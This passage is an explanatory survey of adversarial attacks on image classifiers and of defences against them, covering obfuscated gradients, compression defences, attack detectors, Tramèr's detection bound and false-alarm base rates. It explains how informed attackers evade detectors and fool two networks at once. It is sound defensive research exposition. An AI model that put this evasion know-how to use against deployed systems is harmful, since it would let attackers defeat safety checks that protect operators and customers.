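| Learning rate 0.1 (the default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
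| Learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Best combination of four settings | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Lowering the learning rate protected about half of the pictures from transfer attacks but halved the accuracy under query attacks. A search over four settings found a combination that did better than the default against both. Adversarial training did far better than that combination, with about the same accuracy on unaltered pictures. This suggests that preparing for a well-informed attacker can also be the best way to prepare for two poorly informed ones. But adversarial training takes up to 40 hours on a graphics processor per model, according to Zimmer and Karame.

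### Hidden gradients

Some defences presented as robust to an attacker with full knowledge only make the gradient hard to use. The classifier still makes the same mistakes, but an attacker who follows the gradient in the usual way fails to find them. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients and describe three causes.

The gradient may be missing or wrong. For example, rounding the pixel values makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. The attacker can apply the rounding when she computes the classifier's answer but ignore it when she computes the gradient. This works because the rounded picture closely resembles the original. If the defence changes the picture more, she can compute the gradient using another smooth function that approximates the change.

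One defence of this kind, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to give 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks that could change each pixel by up to about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30% by using a smooth substitute for the encoding in their attack. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the classifier weaker. The developers had trained the classifier against an attack that the encoding hampered, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

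Randomness can also spoil the gradient. Another defence resized each picture to a random size and placed it at a random position in a larger frame, with about 12,500 possible combinations. An attack computed for one combination often fails for the next. When the developers attacked a small sample of combinations at once, the classifier kept 32.8% accuracy. They thought a much larger attack would be computationally impossible, but an attacker can instead average over a few random combinations at each step, as the designers of the 3D-printed turtle did with viewing angles. This reduced the accuracy to 0%, and the classifier gave every attacked picture the label the attackers had chosen in all ten trials.

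A gradient can also vanish or grow uncontrollably when the defence repeats a computation many times. An attacker can again replace that computation with an approximation. This attack cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, which tries to restore each picture to a more natural version before classifying it, from a claimed 46% to 9%.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, all presented as resistant to attackers with full knowledge. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers' attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their claimed robustness held up.

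Certain test results suggest that a defence is hiding its gradient. An attacker with full knowledge may do worse than one without it, as when the Square Attack beat PGD on a classifier with misleading gradients. One large step may work better than many small ones, or a random search may find deceptive pictures that PGD misses. An attack may fail on some pictures even when it is allowed to replace the whole picture. For similar reasons, Croce and colleagues generally admit to their benchmark only classifiers that have usable gradients, give the same answer each time and don't run an optimization as part of their answer.

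Randomized smoothing also relies on noise, but averaging doesn't break it because the smoothing formula limits how much a small change to the input can affect the average. Random resizing has no such limit, so an attacker who averages over the random resizes is attacking average behaviour that the defence does nothing to make robust. A random defence is weak if one deceptive input works for most of the random values. A lidar with random pulse timing doesn't have this weakness, because no single deceptive input works for most of the timings.

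### Compression that imitates natural pictures

Räber and colleagues looked for hidden gradients in defences that compress and reconstruct a picture before classifying it. Most of the compressors they tested are neural networks. Some are designed only to stay close to the original, while others are also designed to look realistic, so they invent plausible detail where compression has removed the real detail. A realistic compressor might replace the texture of a tree's leaves with another natural-looking one, and an attacker's changes may disappear along with the original texture.

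They tested attackers with three levels of knowledge, all of whom had the classifier's gradient. The first didn't know about the compressor. The second could run the compressor but couldn't compute its gradient, so she either ignored the compressor when calculating gradients or trained a network to imitate it. The third had the compressor's true gradient or, for JPEG, a smooth version of it. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet after ten PGD steps with a budget of 4/255. For the second attacker, it shows the result of the more effective method.

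| Compressor | No attack | Unaware of compressor | Can only run compressor | Has compressor's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 5.2% | 8.7% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 29.0% | 16.3% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 47.6% | 35.9% |

Hyperprior is a clear case of a hidden gradient. An attacker using its true gradient achieved nothing, but one using an imitation fooled the classifier almost every time. A PGD attack did about as well when Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers, so the true gradient contained almost no useful information.

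The attacker does better against both versions of CRDR the more she knows, as she should against a real defence. Under the strongest attack, the realistic version kept more than twice the accuracy of the other. But a ten-step attack is weak, and in a test on 5,000 pictures, more steps lowered the realistic version's accuracy considerably.

| PGD steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
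| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

Most of the fall comes in the first 50 steps, and going from 100 to 400 gains the attacker less than two points. By this measure, the realistic version protects about 30% of the pictures it would label correctly without an attack. It therefore gave real protection against a strong attack, but less than good adversarial training does. The nine defended ImageNet models that Djilani and colleagues tested kept 25% to 60% accuracy at the same budget, under a set of attacks that is probably harder to resist.

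A better attack might lower the 19% further. Räber and colleagues found that the loss varied about six times as irregularly around attacked pictures with either version of CRDR as with the classifier alone. At a budget of 16/255, the imitation sometimes gave a stronger attack than the true gradient, which is a sign of a hidden gradient. They argue that realism doesn't cause this, because the loss was slightly less irregular with the realistic version than with the other. Their evidence that realism explains the difference between the two versions is stronger than their evidence that the 19% will last.

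Defences that use diffusion models, which restore a picture by gradually removing noise, are harder to evaluate. One of them took over an hour to process 100 pictures, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR, so testing it with hundreds of attack steps takes a very long time. In a small test with a budget of 8/255, an attack still succeeded about 72% of the time. The slow processing delays an attacker, but the operator also has to run it on every ordinary picture.

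An operator also could not simply add compression to a robust classifier. When Räber and colleagues placed the realistic version of CRDR in front of 11 leading classifiers from RobustBench, all 11 became less accurate.

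## Defence by detection

An operator who can't make a classifier robust can try to recognize deceptive inputs and refuse to act on them. The classifier labels each picture, and a detector checks whether someone built it to fool the classifier. The driver in the car park then succeeds only if the reading program returns her neighbour's number and the detector raises no alarm.

The residual test in a power grid, stateful detection of query attacks and the scale-consistency check for hidden text all defend by detection. Most of the detectors below examine a single picture and raise an alarm if its score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary pictures, so a detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate.

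### Signs of a deceptive picture

Some detectors look for statistics that ordinary pictures rarely have. *FeatureLens* (2025) computes 51 statistics describing a picture's frequencies, gradients, edges and textures, and passes them to a small classifier. Other detectors look for unusual values inside the target network.

A second sign of a deceptive picture is an unstable label. Many such pictures lie just across a decision boundary, so a small further change may restore the correct label. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche, 2021) describes feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colours or smooths the picture and raises an alarm if the classifier's output changes too much. The car park could blur each photograph slightly and read the plate again.

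Detectors can also compare the classifier's output with another model's and treat disagreement as suspicious. This works only to the extent that attacks on the classifier fail to transfer to the other model.

A sign that identifies attacked inputs well in tests may have little to do with deception. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined a detector that separates pictures into common and rare pixel patterns. Attacked pictures of handwritten digits contained much more of the rare patterns, but mostly along the border, where ordinary digits are blank and the attacks had left faint marks. An attacker could avoid this difference by leaving the border unchanged. The difference also disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs.

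### Ten detectors against three attackers

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against three attackers, each trying to make the classifier give a particular wrong label. The unaware attacker had full access to the classifier but didn't know about the detector. The partly informed attacker knew the type of detector and how the operator had trained it, but had neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. The fully informed attacker also had both.

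Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had reported, even against the unaware attacker, because the developers had tested them on weaker attacks. One detector that reads the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, it caught 81% and flagged 28% of ordinary pictures as attacks.

The fully informed attacker evaded all ten detectors. The table shows success rates on handwritten digits, with the average length of the change in brackets, for three detectors that had caught most of the unaware attacker's pictures. With no detector, an attacker with full access to the classifier needs a change of 2.05.

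| Detector | Unaware of the detector | Knows its type | Knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an extra label for attacks | Under 1% | 98% (5.3) | 100% (2.26) |
| Separate detection network | About 2% | Same as above | 100% (2.31) |
| Random dropout | 25% | 98% (4.23) | 98% (3.68) |

Knowing the first detector's type raised the attacker's success rate from under 1% to 98%, and knowing its parameters added only two percentage points. The partly informed attacker needed much larger changes than the fully informed one, but mainly because she also lacked the classifier's parameters in this test. Without a detector, she would have needed a change of 5.1, and the detector increased that by only 4%.

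Two other detectors gave similar results. One measures how closely a picture resembles the training pictures with the same label. An attacker who had 5% of the training data, none of it shared with the operator, did as well against this detector as one with full knowledge. The other detector reads inner layers. Attacks built on one copy of it fooled another copy 84% of the time, and 98% of the time when the changes were 28% larger.

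The dropout detector held up best. It runs the classifier 30 times, switching off different random parts of the network each time, and raises an alarm if the answers vary too much. On CIFAR-10, the fully informed attacker needed changes about five times as large as without the detector, though people still couldn't see them. She can't predict which parts the detector will switch off, so she has to build a picture that fools most of the possible networks, which is nearly as hard as attacking a network she has never seen.

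### Fooling two programs at once

An informed attacker needs a picture that gets the false label without triggering the detector. Suppose she has the gradients of the false label's score and the detector's score. If the two gradients point partly the same way, following the first also raises the detector's score. She can avoid this by removing the part of her change that lies along the second gradient.

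If the cosine between the two gradients is c, the remaining direction raises the false label's score √(1 − c²) times as fast. With a cosine of 0.6 this is 80%, so the attacker needs a change 25% larger. The detector rules out only one of the 3,072 independent directions in a CIFAR-10 picture. This simple model assumes small changes and usable gradients, but it may explain why most of the detectors hindered the attacker so little.

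Carlini and Wagner often merged the classifier and detector into one program by adding an "attack" label with the score (D + 1)Z. Here Z is the classifier's highest score for any label, and D is the detector's score, which is positive when it raises an alarm. For example, if Z is 8 and D is 0.5, the attack label scores 12, so the program returns "attack". If D falls to −0.25, the attack label scores only 6, and the program returns the classifier's top label instead. An ordinary targeted attack on the merged program then finds pictures that fool both parts.

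This approach failed against dropout, which still caught 60% of the pictures, because the detector's score varied too unevenly to guide the search. Carlini and Wagner then looked for pictures that would get the false label from many randomly reduced networks at once, and succeeded 98% of the time.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Detection seems easier than robust classification because the detector doesn't have to work out what an altered picture originally showed. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that this advantage is at most a factor of two in the perturbation budget.

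Tramèr's proof treats the classifier and detector as one system that either labels a picture or rejects it. The system is robust at distance ε if it labels the original picture x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each picture within ε of x. He uses such a system to build a classifier that never rejects a picture.

1. Run the system on the received picture x′. If it returns a label, use that label.
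2. If it rejects x′, search all pictures within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that picture.

Suppose the attacker has changed x into x′, a distance of at most ε/2. The search in step 2 will always find a picture the system accepts, because the system accepts x itself, which lies within ε/2 of x′. If the search finds a different picture first, that picture is also within ε/2 of x′, so it is at most ε from x. The system never gives a wrong label that close to x, so the answer is correct. Any label from step 1 is correct for the same reason. The new classifier is therefore robust at distance ε/2.

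Nobody could run this search on real pictures, because with ε/2 = 4/255 the number of CIFAR-10 pictures to check could have more than 2,900 digits. But the new classifier needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits today's robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A claim to detect attacks at 8/255 should therefore be about as surprising as a claim to classify attacked pictures correctly at 4/255.

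He applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that the results for 12 implied classifiers far more robust than the best then known. One paper's results implied 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of length 1.45, while the best classifier reached 30%. Most of the developers had tested their detectors only against static attacks. Where developers had mathematical guarantees instead of test results, the factor of two held almost exactly. One classifier had 39% guaranteed accuracy at 4/255, and one detector had 37% at 8/255.

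Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector robust at ε if it rejects every picture with a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. However, this detector also rejects ordinary pictures near a decision boundary.

Tramèr's result doesn't rule out good detectors. Somebody may find a way to make classifiers more robust with huge amounts of computing, which would make a strong detection claim less surprising. The proof also requires a proper measure of distance, and attacks that cover part of a picture with a patch don't always have one. It applies only to detectors that withstand every attack within the budget, so a detector that catches only attackers who don't know about it implies nothing about robust classification.

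### Recent detectors

Many recent tests still use attacks that are not designed to evade the detector. *FeatureLens* describes tests with three standard gradient attacks and a ready-made collection of deceptive pictures. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold for 2% false alarms. It describes three test settings, which vary the pictures and the attack method but not the attacker's knowledge of the detector.

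Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, tested one detector both ways. The detector measures how well a picture matches a range of general descriptions, then checks whether the matches form an unusual pattern or shift a lot when the picture is slightly altered. The table shows the chance that the detector gives a random attacked picture a higher score than a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%.

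| Attack | CIFAR-10, unaware | CIFAR-10, informed | STL-10, unaware | STL-10, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.9% | 82.4% | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 99.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 81.4% |
| Warping the picture | 99.9% | 76.9% | 99.5% | 84.1% |

The two sets of tests followed different procedures, so the attacker's knowledge may not explain the whole fall.

The same researchers, Vashagh and Razavi-Far, built another detector specifically for informed attackers in *Learning to Verify* (2026). They copied the classifier and adversarially trained the copy, called the verifier, on pictures that challenge both networks. The detector raises an alarm when the verifier gives a low probability to the classifier's label. The next table shows how often informed attackers evaded this detector and four standard ones, with thresholds set for about 5% false alarms. SVHN is a collection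 of photographed house numbers.

| Detector and budget | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four standard detectors, 8/255 per colour value | 98–100% | 97–99% | 100% |
| Verifier, 8/255 per colour value | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| Verifier, total length 3.0 | 96% | 95% | 38% |

The verifier is clearly better than the standard detectors, but at 1% false alarms it caught only 22% of the PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. Picture size probably explains the last row. A change of length 3.0 is about 1.7 times the longest change the verifier trained on for small CIFAR-10 pictures, but only about 0.6 times the longest for STL-10 pictures at their usual size.

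Adversarial training accounts for most of the verifier's success. Without it, attackers evaded detection 99.8% of the time. The system gives less protection than a good robust classifier. The original classifier labels 93% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and the verifier catches about 43% of attacks, so roughly 40% of pictures are safe at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The best adversarially trained classifier on RobustBench labels 74% correctly under attacks with the same budget, without rejecting any pictures, although it uses a much larger network.

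### Why most alarms are false

Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1%, but many services need a lower rate. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a million inputs include 100 attacks and 999,900 ordinary inputs. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of ordinary inputs would raise 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

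Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because even a perfect rate would add just one real alarm. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. Requiring a second detector with the same error rates to confirm each alarm would also raise the share to about half, if the two detectors' mistakes were independent. But detectors that rely on similar signs will often flag the same harmless pictures.

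An operator can also test several inputs together. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, compare a batch of inputs with a collection of ordinary pictures, checking for differences in how widely their features spread and how they respond to noise. They report almost certain detection of attacks at 4/255 with batches of ten, and say that the method also withstood an informed attacker. In their tests, at least 20% of the inputs in a batch were attacks. If attacks are rare and scattered, a batch of ten will seldom contain more than one, so the method suits an operator who expects many attacks at once. Harmless changes, such as the first snow of winter at the car park, can also trigger it.

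### What an alarm should trigger

In the example above, there are 101 false alarms for every real one. If the operator's response to an alarm costs each honest customer one euro, stopping an attack must save more than about 100 euros for the response to be worthwhile. The car park could reasonably take a second photograph after every alarm, but not close the customer's account.

Kherchouche and colleagues remove noise from the pictures their detector flags and then classify them, instead of rejecting them. Cleaning every picture would blur ordinary ones and cause mistakes, so using the detector limits this damage to flagged pictures. Zhou and colleagues suggest using a detector's alarm to start other defences or send flagged inputs to a person.

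Some attackers want the detector to reject their input. If the car park opens the barrier free of charge whenever the detector rejects a photograph, the driver no longer needs her neighbour's number and only has to trigger the detector, which any sufficiently strange mark might do. If the barrier stays closed, someone could put a sticker on a competitor's van to keep it out. Tramèr's definition does not cover these attacks, because it counts every rejection of an altered picture as a success for the operator.

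An attacker could also send hundreds of crude forgeries to make the staff who check alarms careless before the important forgery arrives. The safest response to an alarm is therefore one that nobody gains by triggering, such as asking an attendant to read the plate, with enough staff to handle a sudden rise in alarms.

### How long a secret detector lasts

Hiding a detector's existence can help a great deal, as the unaware attackers' results show, but an attacker who sees her attempts fail will soon suspect there is one. Suppose the driver's marks would fool the undefended program 90% of the time. Without a detector, she would have only a 1% chance of failing twice in a row. If her surrogate is poor and she expects to succeed 30% of the time, she needs nine straight failures before the chance of such a run without a detector falls below 5%.

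The operator can slow the attacker down by concealing the detector's decisions. If the car park lets flagged cars in and bills the right owner a month later, she gets no feedback from the detector for a month. An immediate rejection reveals the detector's decision, so she can use a label-only query attack on the detector as well as the classifier.

An attacker who suspects a detector still has to guess its type. She can try to evade several common types at once, since each may rule out only a few of the directions in which she could change the input. Hiding the exact model within a type gives little protection. *RAID* (2025), a test of programs that detect AI-generated images, found that attacks built on one detector based on the image model CLIP fooled other CLIP-based detectors at least 77.6% of the time, with changes of 16/255 or more.

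Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defence should rely on a secret that is easy to replace, but a detector's type is hard to replace. The operator can change the parameters by retraining the same type of detector on new data, but Carlini and Wagner's partly informed attackers succeeded without knowing the parameters. The operator would therefore have to keep switching to new types of detector, and an attacker who has practised on the published ones may need only a few attempts to adapt.
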